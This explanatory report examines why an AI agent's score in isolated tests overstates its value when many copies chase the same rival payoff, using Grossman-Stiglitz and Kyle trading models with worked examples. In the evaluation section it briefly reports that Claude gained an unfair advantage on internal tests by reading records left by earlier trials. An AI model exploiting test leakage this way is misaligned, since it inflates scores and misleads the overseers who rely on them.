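# Why an AI agent's measured value falls when many copies pursue the same objective

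## What a test of one agent measures

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions in pursuit of an objective, such as booking a flight or trading shares. Developers and buyers judge agents by their scores in evaluations, where an agent usually works alone in a test environment. An accurate score can still mislead if the agent succeeds by capturing something limited, such as an underpriced share. Everyone who runs the same agent then competes for the same share, and each user gets less than the test showed. An agent that scores very well can therefore be worth almost nothing to each user once everyone runs it, even though the agent itself has not changed.

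Economists have studied versions of this problem for decades, especially in financial markets, where it leads to the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody could earn back the cost of gathering it. Software makes the problem larger because it is easy to copy. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances, and that developers still build and test these systems in isolation.

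### What an evaluation holds fixed

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from January 2026, describes the usual parts of an evaluation. A task has defined inputs and a criterion for success. The agent attempts the task in an environment, such as a copy of an airline's booking system, and each attempt is called a trial. A grader then scores the trial, often by checking the environment's final state. A flight-booking agent passes if a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what it told the customer. Because a model's output varies from run to run, developers run several trials of each task.

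Anthropic advises, with good reason, that each trial start from a clean environment, "isolated" from the others. On some internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left by earlier trials. Trials that share a memory limit can also all fail together for a reason unrelated to the agent's skill. But isolation also removes every effect that one copy of the agent would have on another. A thousand isolated trials measure how often one agent can book an available seat, but not what happens when a thousand agents look for the last forty seats. Running more trials only makes the estimate for one agent alone more precise.

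*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind this practice. It argues that mainstream machine learning treats the environment as independent of what the agent does, expects conditions in use to match those in the test, and treats other agents as a predictable part of the environment. The standard formal model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the rewards, do not depend on the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). Once other people and systems react to the policy, both can change, and a score computed under the old ones no longer describes the agent's performance in use. The paper illustrates this with an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables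 for their users, and the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty, even though each system has done exactly what its developers wanted.

Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called performative prediction, in which using a model changes what it predicts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a model that forecasts a student's success partly from the number of books at home. A family that discovers this can buy books, which makes the number of books a poorer guide to the student's success. In this example and the restaurant one, the score becomes less accurate only after someone reacts, but copies of an agent can worsen each other's results just by being present.

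Evaluators of public policy have made the same mistake. Heckman, Lochner and Taber's 1998 paper *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* simulated a $500 increase in the college tuition subsidy, using a model of the American economy of the mid-1980s. With wages fixed, as the usual method assumes, college attendance rose by 5.3 percent. When wages could adjust, it rose by 0.46 percent, because more graduates mean a smaller wage advantage for each graduate, and students in the model foresee this. Both figures come from a simulation, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. But the paper's explanation of the error applies well to tests of one AI agent. It traces the error to an assumption that suits drug trials, that treating one patient does not affect anyone else.

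### One prize, many copies

In this report, agents are *copies* if they run on the same or similar models and have the same objective. The average value that each copy obtains when n copies are active is v(n), and this function is the *value curve*. An ordinary evaluation estimates v(1), the *isolated score*. The total value is V(n) = n × v(n). The *marginal contribution* of the nth copy is the change it makes to the total, V(n) − V(n−1). The *adoption share* is the fraction of participants in a setting who use the agent.

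Suppose a prize of 100 is hidden and the agent always finds it. One copy working alone gets 100. If more copies find it together and split it equally, two get 50 each, ten get 10 each, and a hundred get 1 each. If the first finder kept everything, the average would be the same, but luck would decide who got the prize. By contrast, an agent that translates a letter for an owner who values being able to read it at 100 still provides that full value when another copy translates somebody else's letter.

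| Active copies | Prize: v(n) | Prize: V(n) | Prize: marginal contribution | Translation: v(n) | Translation: V(n) | Translation: marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

The two agents score the same when tested alone, and no number of such tests would tell them apart. They differ because the prize is a *rival payoff*, a gain that one agent can take only by leaving less for the others, and the translated letter is not. Whether a payoff is rival depends more on the gain the owner wants than on the name of the task. Someone who sells translations, for example, may well find that having many copies at work lowers the fee. Many tasks fall between the prize and the letter, and on some of them copies help one another.

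Owners keep adding copies because each copy earns its owner a share of the prize, even when its marginal contribution to the total is zero. The owner of the tenth copy receives 10, but the total is still 100, so that 10 comes from the other nine, whose shares drop from about 11.1 to 10. If running a copy costs 2, one copy leaves its owner 98 and ten copies leave their owners 80 between them. At fifty copies the running costs use up the entire prize, and at a hundred the owners together lose 100. Each owner who joins, up to the fiftieth copy, at least breaks even, so an owner who looks only at the return on one copy has no reason to stay out.

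An average also doesn't show how far copies succeed and fail together. In a model in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), every copy in a population chooses between the same two actions. One action is rewarded in 80 percent of generations and the other in the remaining 20 percent. The rewarded action is the same for every copy in a generation, and copies that choose wrongly leave no successors. A single copy does best to choose the likelier action, but if every copy does so, the population dies out the first time the other action is rewarded. Long-run growth is highest when 80 percent of copies choose the likelier action and 20 percent choose the other. The copies don't compete in this model, so the harm comes only from their similarity, though in markets similarity and competition tend to occur together.

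### Why most of the evidence comes from finance

In investing, *alpha* is the return left after subtracting what a fund should earn on average for the risk it takes. A *factor* is a measurable trait of securities, such as past return, that has predicted their later returns. A fund that buys the shares that rose most last year is trading on a factor, which is one kind of signal. *Alpha decay* is the decline over time in the excess return from a signal.

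*Price impact* is the movement of a price caused by buying or selling. *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (Pedersen, 2018) describes how this happens regularly when a share joins a stock index. The funds that track the index all buy the share at once and push up its price, so they pay more than an investor who bought beforehand. *Crowding* means that many traders hold or trade the same positions for the same reason. Together, price impact and crowding make v(n) slope downward in a market, because each additional copy that tries to buy the underpriced share has to pay a higher price.

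Meng and Chen (2026) note in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* that two funds with similar forecasts crowd each other in this way however they place their orders, while two funds with different forecasts do not, even if they use the same software to place orders. In their model, AI makes each fund's predictions more accurate, but its wide adoption makes it harder to profit from predicting the market. They test the model on simulated data, so it shows how both can be true but not how large the effect is in real markets.

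A test of one agent cannot show v(n), and a single firm has similar difficulty detecting crowding. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) discusses an investment fund, Situational Awareness, that had concentrated on chip makers, data-center companies and power suppliers that many others also held. Those shares later reversed sharply because so many investors had taken the same side. The fund's own list of holdings could not have shown its exposure, which depended on what everybody else owned.

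Finance supplies most of the evidence, partly because its payoffs are plainly rival. Pedersen starts from the economist William Sharpe's 1991 argument that, before costs, the average actively managed dollar must earn the same as the average passively managed one, so whatever one active investor gains, another loses. Pedersen, who has a stake in the answer as a principal at an investment firm, replies that this holds only for a fixed set of securities. Companies issue and buy back shares, and indexes change their members. Passive investors have to trade to keep up, often at worse prices, and active investors as a group can profit from those trades. This weakens the zero-sum result, but the gains are still rival because they come at passive investors' expense.

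Markets also record prices, and investors were copying one another's strategies long before they used AI agents, so researchers can compare a strategy's returns before and after others adopted it. However, *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) warns that a factor's returns can fall for reasons other than crowding after the factor becomes widely known.

### Value to whom

So far, "value" has meant value to the people who run the agent. Each owner receives v(n), and all owners together receive V(n). People who do not use the agent may also gain or lose, and neither quantity includes this *spillover*.

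Stiglitz (2014), in *Tapping the Brakes*, gives the example of two people who want one umbrella when there is a 50% chance of rain. If neither knows the weather, they have equal prospects. If one of them finds out in advance, that person ends up with the umbrella exactly when it rains. The informed person's gain comes entirely from the other person, so together they gain nothing, and they are worse off by whatever the forecast cost. Stiglitz uses the example to argue against high-frequency trading, where firms spend heavily to learn things a moment before others do.

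*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) compares the value of a forecast when one person has it with its value when everyone does. In its example, many identical people own corn today and claims on next year's corn, which will be plentiful in one state of the world and scarce in the other. One person who secretly learns which state is coming can sell the claims that are about to become worthless, at prices that do not yet reflect the news. That person's expected utility, a numerical measure of how well off they expect to be, rises from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns the same thing, prices move at once, everyone ends up holding what they held before, and expected utility stays at 9.54. The community should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, even though it is as accurate as it was for the lone trader.

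Hirshleifer then lets people invest as well as trade, which changes the answer. If everyone has the forecast, they can all invest for the state that will occur, and the community is better off. A person who alone has the forecast doesn't produce this benefit, because at the old prices they can earn more by investing for the wrong state and selling the result to people who don't know which state is coming. As the knowledge spreads, that person's advantage shrinks and the community starts to benefit.

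Spillovers can reach people who made no choice themselves. When Heckman and colleagues simulated a much larger subsidy of $5,000, people who would not attend college either way gained about $9,500 in lifetime earnings because their kind of labor had become scarcer, then lost practically all of it to the taxes that paid for the subsidy. In securities markets, the main spillover comes through *price informativeness*, the fraction of the knowable variation in an asset's value that its price reveals. Pedersen imagines a market in which nobody studies companies and everyone buys part of every new share issue at whatever price the seller sets. Almost any company could raise money for a while. After enough of them had failed, investors would leave, and even sound companies could not raise money. Agents that study companies could therefore earn their owners almost nothing and still be useful to a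 firm that needs capital and has never run such an agent.

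## The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox

If share prices already reflected everything research could reveal, nobody could earn back the cost of doing it. But if nobody did any research, prices could not reflect its findings, and the first person to do some could make a large profit. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices can only partly reflect costly information, because they have to stay inaccurate enough for the people who do the research to earn back its cost.

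Grossman and Stiglitz turned this argument into a model that gives the profit from research at every level of adoption. The model therefore provides a value curve for a simple AI agent that studies a company and estimates what its shares are worth.

### How the price gives information away

Traders in the model can hold cash, which earns no interest here, or shares in one company. Each share will turn out to be worth u, which has two parts:

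u = θ + ε

Any trader can pay a cost c to learn θ (theta) before trading, but nobody can learn ε (epsilon) in advance. The two parts are independent, and each follows a bell curve. The number of shares for sale per trader, x, also varies at random, perhaps because some owners suddenly need cash. Traders cannot observe this random supply, which is the *noise* in the model.

All traders dislike risk to the same degree, a, however rich they are. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. Such a trader buys more shares when their expected value is further above the price P, and fewer when their value is more uncertain:

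informed demand = (θ − P) / (a × Var(ε))

uninformed demand = (E[u | P] − P) / (a × Var[u | P])

Var stands for variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. E[u | P] is the value a trader expects after seeing the price, and Var[u | P] is the uncertainty that remains. If a share s of traders is informed (the adoption share), the price settles where demand per trader equals supply:

s × (informed demand) + (1 − s) × (uninformed demand) = x

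Uninformed traders know from long experience how prices and values move together. When θ is high, informed traders buy and the price rises, so a high price suggests good news. But it could also mean that few shares were for sale. In the equation above, θ and x affect the price only through the combination

w = θ − (a × Var(ε) / s) × x

where x is measured from its average. An uninformed trader can work out w from the price but cannot separate its two ingredients. When more traders are informed, s is larger, random supply has less weight in w, and the price becomes a better guide to θ. Price informativeness is therefore

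I = Var(θ) / [Var(θ) + (a × Var(ε) / s)² × Var(x)]

The gross gain from being informed is the most that a trader would pay to learn θ. Write k for the ratio of knowable to unknowable variance, Var(θ) / Var(ε). Then

gross gain = (1 / 2a) × ln(1 + k × (1 − I))

This gain is largest when the price reveals nothing and falls to zero when the price reveals everything. As long as it exceeds c, more traders buy the information. Their trades make the price more informative, which lowers the gain for everyone who has bought. Buying stops when the gross gain equals c, which happens when

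1 − I = (e^(2ac) − 1) / k

The left side is the part of the knowable variation that is not reflected in the price. It shrinks if the information becomes cheaper or better, or if traders become less cautious. The condition applies whenever some traders buy the information and others do not.

### A worked example

Let a = 1, let θ and ε each have variance 1, and let supply have variance 0.25 and mean zero, so that random sales and purchases balance over time. Information costs 0.2. Price informativeness is then s² / (s² + 0.25).

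| Informed share | Price informativeness | Gross gain from being informed | Net gain after paying 0.2 | Uninformed trader's gain from trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.347 | 0.147 | 0.203 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.294 | 0.094 | 0.112 |
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.091 | −0.109 | 0.020 |

The first trader to buy the information gains 0.347 before its cost and 0.147 after it. The net gain falls to 0.094 when a quarter of traders have bought it, and to zero at about 51 percent. (The informed share and price informativeness are both about 0.51 here only by coincidence.) If everyone bought the information, each trader would have been better off not buying it, so adoption stops at about half.

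A test of one agent in a market where nobody else had it would measure a gain of 0.347. Once adoption has settled, competition has removed the *net* private gain, so the agent's users are no better off than traders without it. The gross gain still equals the agent's cost: a user who gave it up would save 0.2 but lose trading gains worth 0.2.

Lowering the cost of information does not restore the profit. At a cost of 0.1, the first buyer nets 0.247, but the informed share rises to about 94 percent, informativeness rises from 0.51 to 0.78, and the net gain is again zero. Everyone buys only when the cost falls below about 0.091, and each buyer then nets slightly more than an uninformed trader would. Informativeness stops at 0.80 however cheap the information becomes, because random supply still hides part of θ.

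Now suppose a better version of the agent can predict three quarters of the total variation in the share's value, up from half, and still costs 0.2. The first buyer's net gain rises from 0.147 to 0.493. At the new equilibrium the net gain is again zero, and the proportion of informed traders has fallen from 51 to 46 percent. The price now reveals so much (informativeness is 0.84) that fewer traders find the agent worth its cost. Grossman and Stiglitz showed that better information can raise or lower this proportion, because it helps its buyers but also reaches everyone else through the price.

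In the previous section's hidden-prize example, extra copies only divided a fixed sum. Extra informed traders also divide the gains from trading with the uninformed among more people, but they reduce the informed traders' advantage too, because each one's trades leak some of the information to the uninformed.

### Who benefits from the better price

Uninformed traders get part of the research free. When 51 percent of traders are informed, the price removes about half of the uninformed traders' uncertainty about θ, so they forecast better and lose less by being uninformed.

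This does not make them better off overall. In the example, an uninformed trader's gain from trading falls from 0.203 when nobody is informed to 0.056 at equilibrium. These traders earn money by buying shares from people who need to sell, at a discount that compensates for the risk. As the price becomes more accurate, the risk and the discount shrink, and informed traders take the better bargains. Even if the information were free and everyone had it, each trader would gain only 0.112, less than the 0.203 they would gain if nobody could learn θ. The people behind the random supply benefit instead, since their average loss on their trades would halve, from 0.50 to 0.25 per trader.

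In *Welfare Effects of the Allocation of Talent to Financial Trading*, Arnold and Zelzner (2020) examined whether informative prices are good for society, a question on which Grossman and Stiglitz made no claim. Arnold and Zelzner added a career choice to the Grossman-Stiglitz model, so that talented people become either informed traders or entrepreneurs who start companies and sell shares in them. When prices follow companies' prospects closely, bad news lowers the price before entrepreneurs can sell. Entrepreneurs therefore bear more of the risk, and fewer people want to start companies. In most of the cases Arnold and Zelzner computed, society would do better with no informed traders.

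Their result does not account for companies learning from their own share prices. *Informed Trading, Investment, and Welfare* includes that effect and finds that more informed trading always raises the value of firms, though the traders may gain or lose. It also finds that uninformed traders do not lose money on average to informed traders if some of the uninformed are indifferent to risk. So the model supports a narrow claim about spillovers, that people who do not buy the information can forecast better because others did. Whether they end up richer depends on how they were earning money before.

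### Why the model needs noise

Without the random supply, the paradox returns. If any fraction of traders learns θ, however small, the others can infer it exactly from the price. The gross gain from learning θ is then zero, so each informed trader would do better not to pay the 0.2. But if nobody learns θ, the price reveals nothing, and the first trader to buy the information would net 0.147. The market therefore has no equilibrium. This holds for any cost below 0.347, the most a lone buyer would pay. At a higher cost nobody buys the information, and the market can stay uninformed.

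Very little noise is enough to restore an equilibrium, and the amount hardly affects how much the price reveals. If the variance of supply in the example falls to a hundredth of its value, about 5 percent of traders buy the information instead of 51 percent, but informativeness is still 0.51. With less noise, each informed trader reveals more through the price, so fewer traders can earn back the cost of the information, and the two effects cancel exactly. Noise therefore determines how many traders buy the information, while the accuracy of the price depends on the information's cost and quality.

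Trading also dwindles as noise disappears. With few informed traders and little random supply, almost everyone has the same beliefs, so nobody has much reason to trade. Grossman and Stiglitz argue that if running a market costs anything, the market would close for lack of business before noise reached zero.

### Objections to the model

Each trader in the model ignores the effect of their own orders on the price. The economist Martin Hellwig called such traders schizophrenic in 1980, because they understand that prices carry other people's information but not that their own trades move prices. *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Vives, 2014) replies that ignoring one's own effect is correct in a market with very many small traders. Traders large enough to notice their effect hold back, which changes how fast their profits fall. The assumption suits an agent whose copies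 belong to many separate owners, but not one whose copies are all run by a single firm. Separate owners' copies may together move the price a great deal, but no single owner can change that by staying out.

The noise itself is harder to defend, because someone has to keep trading for reasons unrelated to value and lose money by it. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) describes such people as a hypothesis of the theory. One common answer is to replace them with ordinary investors who trade to rebalance their risks after their holdings change unexpectedly. These trades hide information just as well, without the assumption that anyone is foolish.

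Vives resolved the paradox without relying on noise. In his model, traders value the same asset differently. For example, a bank bidding for cash from a central bank has its own need for that cash and a view of what other banks would pay for it. Its private research helps it estimate both. Even if the price perfectly combined everyone's information, the bank could not learn its own needs from the price alone, so it would still benefit from research. This works only if traders' valuations are not too similar, and the paradox returns as they approach a single common value. Copies of an agent that all want the same thing, such as the resale profit on a share, are close to that common-value case, so this solution does little for them.

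*On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (Breugem, 2026) instead attributes the paradox to the assumption about risk. In its model, a share will be worth either 1 or 0, and several groups of traders each have a private signal about which. The correct way to combine independent signals is to add their log-odds (the logarithm of the odds each signal implies). Traders with constant absolute risk aversion produce a price that does this, so it reveals all their private information. Traders with logarithmic utility, who take larger risks when they are richer, produce a price that averages probabilities instead, which loses information.

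If three equally rich groups each have log-odds of 0, each thinks the probability is 0.50, so the price is 0.50. If their log-odds are 2, −1 and −1, the evidence still adds up to 0 and the correct probability is still 0.50, but the groups' own estimates are 0.88, 0.27 and 0.27, which average to a price of 0.47. A trader who sees only the price therefore cannot recover the total evidence. This assumes that traders do not learn from the price. Breugem used a computer to solve the harder case in which they do, for three groups, and found that the price still does not reveal all the evidence.

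The paper is a preliminary draft, and its claim that the same result appears when noise shrinks gradually to zero rests on an assumption of continuity that Breugem has not proved for this model. The effect can also be small. Before traders learn from the price, the price hides only about 1 percent of the variation in the combined evidence when the groups are alike, but about 60 percent in an extreme case where the boldest group knows least. More important for an agent's value, Breugem's equilibrium also leaves the last buyer of information with no net gain, even though he gives a different reason why prices hide information.

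The model also assumes that uninformed traders interpret prices correctly. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) tested this with AI agents trading in a prediction market, where people bet on uncertain events. In the hardest setting, which required more than two steps of reasoning about what the others' behavior revealed, even the most capable agents tested struggled to combine their information. If traders in real markets read prices this badly, informed traders could keep more of their advantage than the model predicts.

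### Can cheap analysis make prices worse?

In the Grossman-Stiglitz model, cheaper information always makes prices more informative until everyone has it. Simonian (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, a report for the CFA Institute, that AI could instead make prices less informative. Large language models have brought the cost of reading company filings and news close to zero. Investors can therefore test huge numbers of patterns for predicting returns, and many will appear to work by luck. If an investor tests 10,000 worthless signals and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false positive on each, about 500 will pass. When several investors find the same false pattern and trade on it, they push prices away from what companies are worth.

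Simonian concludes that the scarce resource is now validation, the work of telling real patterns from false ones. Investors who do this well profit from the mistakes of those who do not, and they keep spending on it until further checking is no longer profitable. He adds that validation may sometimes be impossible, because a developer may replace a language model before an investor has collected enough data to test signals from the old version. He also accepts that fast trading still requires expensive equipment, which limits how many false signals anyone can act on.

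The 500 false signals are a worst case. The strictest standard correction for testing many patterns at once would let through, on average, only 0.05 false signals from 10,000 patterns. It would also reject many weak patterns that are real, so careful investors still have to weigh accepting false patterns against missing real ones. But the error rate depends on how they test as well as on how easily they can search.

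Simonian offers no formal equilibrium model, but the Grossman-Stiglitz model can represent much of his argument. People who trade on false patterns trade for reasons unrelated to value, so they add noise. In the example, doubling the variance of supply leaves price informativeness at 0.51, because the extra noise makes real information more profitable and the informed share of traders rises from 51 to 72 percent. Prices become less informative only when the variance reaches almost four times its original level, because by then every trader is informed and no more can become informed. At eight times the original level, informativeness is 0.33. False patterns can therefore make prices less informative, but only if they add a great deal of noise or the people who could correct them are unable to do so.

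Informativeness would fall much sooner if reliable information became more expensive. In the example, raising its cost from 0.2 to 0.3 would reduce informativeness from 0.51 to 0.18. Simonian's prediction is most plausible if AI makes candidate signals cheap but dependable ones more expensive. He cites the frequent replacement of models as a reason to worry about this, but gives no data on the cost of validation. Cheap computing could just as easily lower that cost.

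*Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2023) reaches the opposite conclusion using a formal model of the search for predictors. Fund managers pay for each round of search, which produces a predictor of random quality, and stop when they find one that is good enough. When search is cheaper, they hold out for better predictors, so average quality improves and prices become more informative. Managers' average profits may rise at first as search gets cheaper, but they eventually fall because prices leave less to discover. The result depends on managers being able to tell how good a predictor is, which Simonian doubts.

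Cheap information can also do harm when nobody makes a mistake. *Data abundance and asset price informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2018), an earlier paper by the same economists, models a market where rough signals arrive before precise ones. If rough signals become cheaper, prices reflect them sooner, which leaves less profit for investors who wait to do careful research. Fewer investors then pay for the precise signals, and prices can end up less informative.

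*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) finds a related effect specific to AI that analyzes public data. An investor whose AI can already infer strong sales from public reports learns less from a supplier's private tip and trades less on it, so less private information reaches the price. At the same time, the price conveys more of the AI's analysis to people who could not have done it themselves. In Shimao's numerical model of a market, as advanced AI spreads, the information that prices add beyond the best public analysis falls by about 13 percent, while the information they give a less capable observer rises by about 36 percent. Price informativeness can therefore rise or fall in the same market, depending on what the observer already knows.

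Shimao also measured what an investor gains by upgrading to the stronger AI, which is close to the gross gain in the Grossman-Stiglitz model. In markets where neural networks learned to trade, wider adoption cut this gain by 44 percent. That figure averages three training runs in an artificial market, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. A check on real data is consistent with this direction. Across 58,807 quarterly results of American companies, adding current market data such as the share price reduced a simple model's forecasting error by 0.60 percent and a richer model's by only 0.14 percent, because the price gave the simple model more new information.

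Evidence from real trading mostly supports the original prediction over Simonian's. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment. It found that trading volume fell during outages, especially for companies with recent news, and that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that hedge funds' use of generative AI made prices more efficient, although it at first widened the gap between better and worse informed investors. The funds that adopted it earned 2 to 4 percent a year more than other hedge funds after adjusting for risk, so competition had not yet removed their advantage.

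Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found both effects when they compared two websites between 2022 and 2024. On Seeking Alpha, where editors select the articles, AI-written content helped prices reflect information. On the unmoderated forum WallStreetBets, it increased both discussion and noise trading. The second result fits Simonian's broader worry about noise, but the researchers attribute the difference to the sites' rules and their users' motives, not to investors searching through too many signals.

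## How profit per copy falls as copies are added

Traders in the Grossman-Stiglitz model ignore their own effect on the price. Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) models a single informed trader who takes it into account. This trader is indifferent to risk but limits the size of the order, because a larger order worsens the price of every share in it. Adding identical informed traders to Kyle's market shows how an agent's value changes with the number of copies when the copies belong to separate owners.

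### One round of trading

Informed traders in this market know what a share is worth, while noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. Market makers set the price and take the other side of everyone's orders. They see only the total order, so they cannot tell whether a large purchase comes from an informed trader or a noise trader. Competition holds their average profit at zero, so the price equals their best estimate of the share's value given the total order.

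Let d be the gap between the share's true value and its price before trading, and let z be the noise traders' net order. Both follow bell curves centered on zero, and they are independent. Market makers raise the price by an amount λ (lambda) for each share ordered:

price change = λ × (informed orders + z)

Suppose one copy orders x shares and the other copies together order X. Since z averages zero, the copy expects a profit of

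x × (d − λ × (x + X))

which is largest when x = (d − λX) / (2λ). The copies are identical, so X = (n − 1) × x, and each one orders

x = d / (λ × (n + 1))

On average, the orders of n copies together close n/(n + 1) of the gap. One copy closes half of it, two close two thirds, and ten close 91 percent. Each copy accounts for the higher price it will pay for its own shares, but not the higher price its order imposes on the other copies. Rival manufacturers overproduce for the same reason.

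Market makers choose λ with this behavior in mind. Their best estimate of d rises with the total order at a rate equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the total order. With sd for standard deviation, this comes to

λ = √n / (n + 1) × sd(d) / sd(z)

Now write s for sd(d) × sd(z). Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, give the resulting profits and price informativeness:

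v(n) = s / (√n × (n + 1))

V(n) = s × √n / (n + 1)

price informativeness = n / (n + 1)

| Copies | Profit per copy (in units of s) | Total profit (in units of s) | Information in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.471 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.287 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 99% |

If the standard deviation is $1 for the gap and one million shares for noise orders, s is $1 million. The expected profit is then $500,000 for a lone copy, about $28,700 for each of ten copies, and $990 for each of a hundred.

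If a hundred copies split the lone copy's profit, each would get $5,000. They each get a fifth of that because the total profit also shrinks, so every copy after the first has a negative marginal contribution. The copies' total order grows only with √n, while the margin on each share falls to d/(n + 1). Market makers break even, so noise traders' losses equal informed traders' gains, and noise traders lose 80 percent less to a hundred copies than to one. If owners also had to pay for the information, as in the Grossman-Stiglitz model, they would stop adding copies once v(n) fell to its cost.

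These figures overstate what the copies would earn if their developer had tuned the agent in isolation. In the formula, each copy knows how many others are trading and orders less because of them. An agent tuned in isolation would order enough to close half the gap by itself. If market makers also kept pricing as though there were one informed trader, two such copies would close the whole gap and earn nothing, and three would overshoot it and lose money.

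### Several rounds of trading

Kyle showed that, with more than one round, a lone informed trader feeds information into the price gradually, and at a constant rate when trading is continuous. The trader's expected profit doubles, from s/2 in a single round to s in continuous trading.

Adding a second copy makes waiting less profitable, because one copy can take now whatever the other leaves for later. If there are two rounds, each with half the noise trading, one informed trader reveals 31 percent of the information in the first round, while two identical traders reveal 56 percent. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) showed that as the time between rounds shrinks toward zero, even two identical traders reveal everything immediately. Noise traders then deal at close to the true value and lose almost nothing, so the informed traders' combined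 profit also shrinks toward zero. In a market that trades often enough, v(1) is s and v(2) is close to zero.

No real market reaches that limit, and the result also assumes that traders are indifferent to risk. Vives (2009), in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*, reports that identical traders who dislike risk reveal their information even faster, because trading early lets them avoid later uncertainty about the price. When trading is continuous, traders with the same signal have no equilibrium of the simple linear kind that Kyle found if they are indifferent to risk, but Li (2026), in *Continuous-Time Trading with Multiple Insiders and Price Impact*, showed that they do have one if they dislike risk.

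### Why sameness matters

In *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others*, Foster and Viswanathan (1996) gave each informed trader a different estimate of the share's value. They found that the correlation between these estimates strongly affects both profits and how informative prices are. They relied partly on simulated examples. Choi and Larsen (2026) were the first to prove that the model always has an equilibrium, in *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders*. They also proved that, as trading rounds become more frequent, the model approaches Back, Cao and Willard's (2000) continuous version.

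For two traders, the equations of the continuous version have a simple solution. Let the share's value be the sum of the two traders' signals, and let r be the correlation between the signals. After a fraction t of the trading period, the share of the information still missing from the price is

1 / (1 + (1 + r) / (1 − r) × ln(1 / (1 − t)))

The solution also determines the price impact at each moment, and therefore the traders' profits. The total information and the amount of noise trading are the same in every row of the table, and only r changes. The last row shows the limit for identical traders.

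| Correlation of signals | Profit of one trader alone (in units of s) | Profit of each when both trade (in units of s) | Part of the period before half the information is in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | none |

This example has at most two traders, so the number of traders alone cannot explain the fall in profit. As the signals become more alike, each trader knows more about the share and would score higher when tested alone, but earns less when the other is present. A developer who chose between these agents by their scores in isolated tests would pick the ones that earn the least together.

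Two traders with unrelated signals reveal their information more slowly at first than a lone trader, who gets half of it into the price halfway through the period. Vives explains this as a waiting game. A trader who has one of the signals learns more from order flow than the market makers do, so an aggressive order reveals more to the rival than to the market makers. Each trader therefore holds back, hoping the other will reveal something first.

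Dridi and Germain found that traders in the one-round market can also benefit from differing. Each trader sees the share's value plus an independent error. If the error's variance is 3.5 times that of the value, a trader alone earns 0.236 of s, less than half of what a perfectly informed trader would earn alone. Among ten such traders, though, each earns 0.037, while each of ten perfectly informed traders earns 0.029. Independent errors make the traders' orders less alike, which weakens competition enough to more than offset the profit each loses by knowing less. Ten copies of one model might well share the same error, in which case each would earn only 0.014.

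The benefit requires at least four traders. With errors of this size, total profit rises until there are eight traders and then declines toward zero as more are added. Dridi and Germain describe a case in which total profit stays above zero however many traders there are, but the size of each trader's error has to grow with the number of traders.

Mixed populations are closer to most real markets. *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* (Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov, 2014) models a one-round market with almost any pattern of correlation among traders' signals. In one case, a few traders have scarce information while a growing number of others share different information. As the second group grows, the market approaches the outcome it would have if that group were absent and the market makers had its information themselves. So when many traders run copies of the same agent,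 the copies' information ends up in the price without earning them a profit, but a trader who knows something the agent does not can still profit.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) extends this reasoning to trading models. It measures the similarity of two models by how much knowing one's forecasts helps to compress the other's. It proposes that when similarity is high, information reaches prices faster and each model holding that information earns less from it. This claim is theoretical, and how much it matters in practice depends on how similar AI agents' trades are, which researchers can measure directly.

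### How orders move real prices

Kyle's market makers move the price in proportion to the total order. In real markets, a large order moves the price roughly in proportion to its square root:

price impact = Y × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

Here Y is a number near 1. An order ten times as large moves the price only about three times as far. Economists call this the *square-root law*, and it applies to large orders that a trader splits into many small trades.

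Earlier tests of the square-root law of price impact mostly used the records of single firms. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), Sato and Kanazawa used data from every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated consecutive purchases or sales by the same trader as one large order and estimated the exponent, which is 0.5 under the law. It averaged 0.489 across 2,299 measurements of individual stocks and 0.493 across 1,293 active traders. They then simulated prices that followed the law exactly. The average estimate for stocks was again 0.489, and the estimates varied between stocks nearly as much as in the real data, so the small shortfall from 0.5 probably comes from the estimation method.

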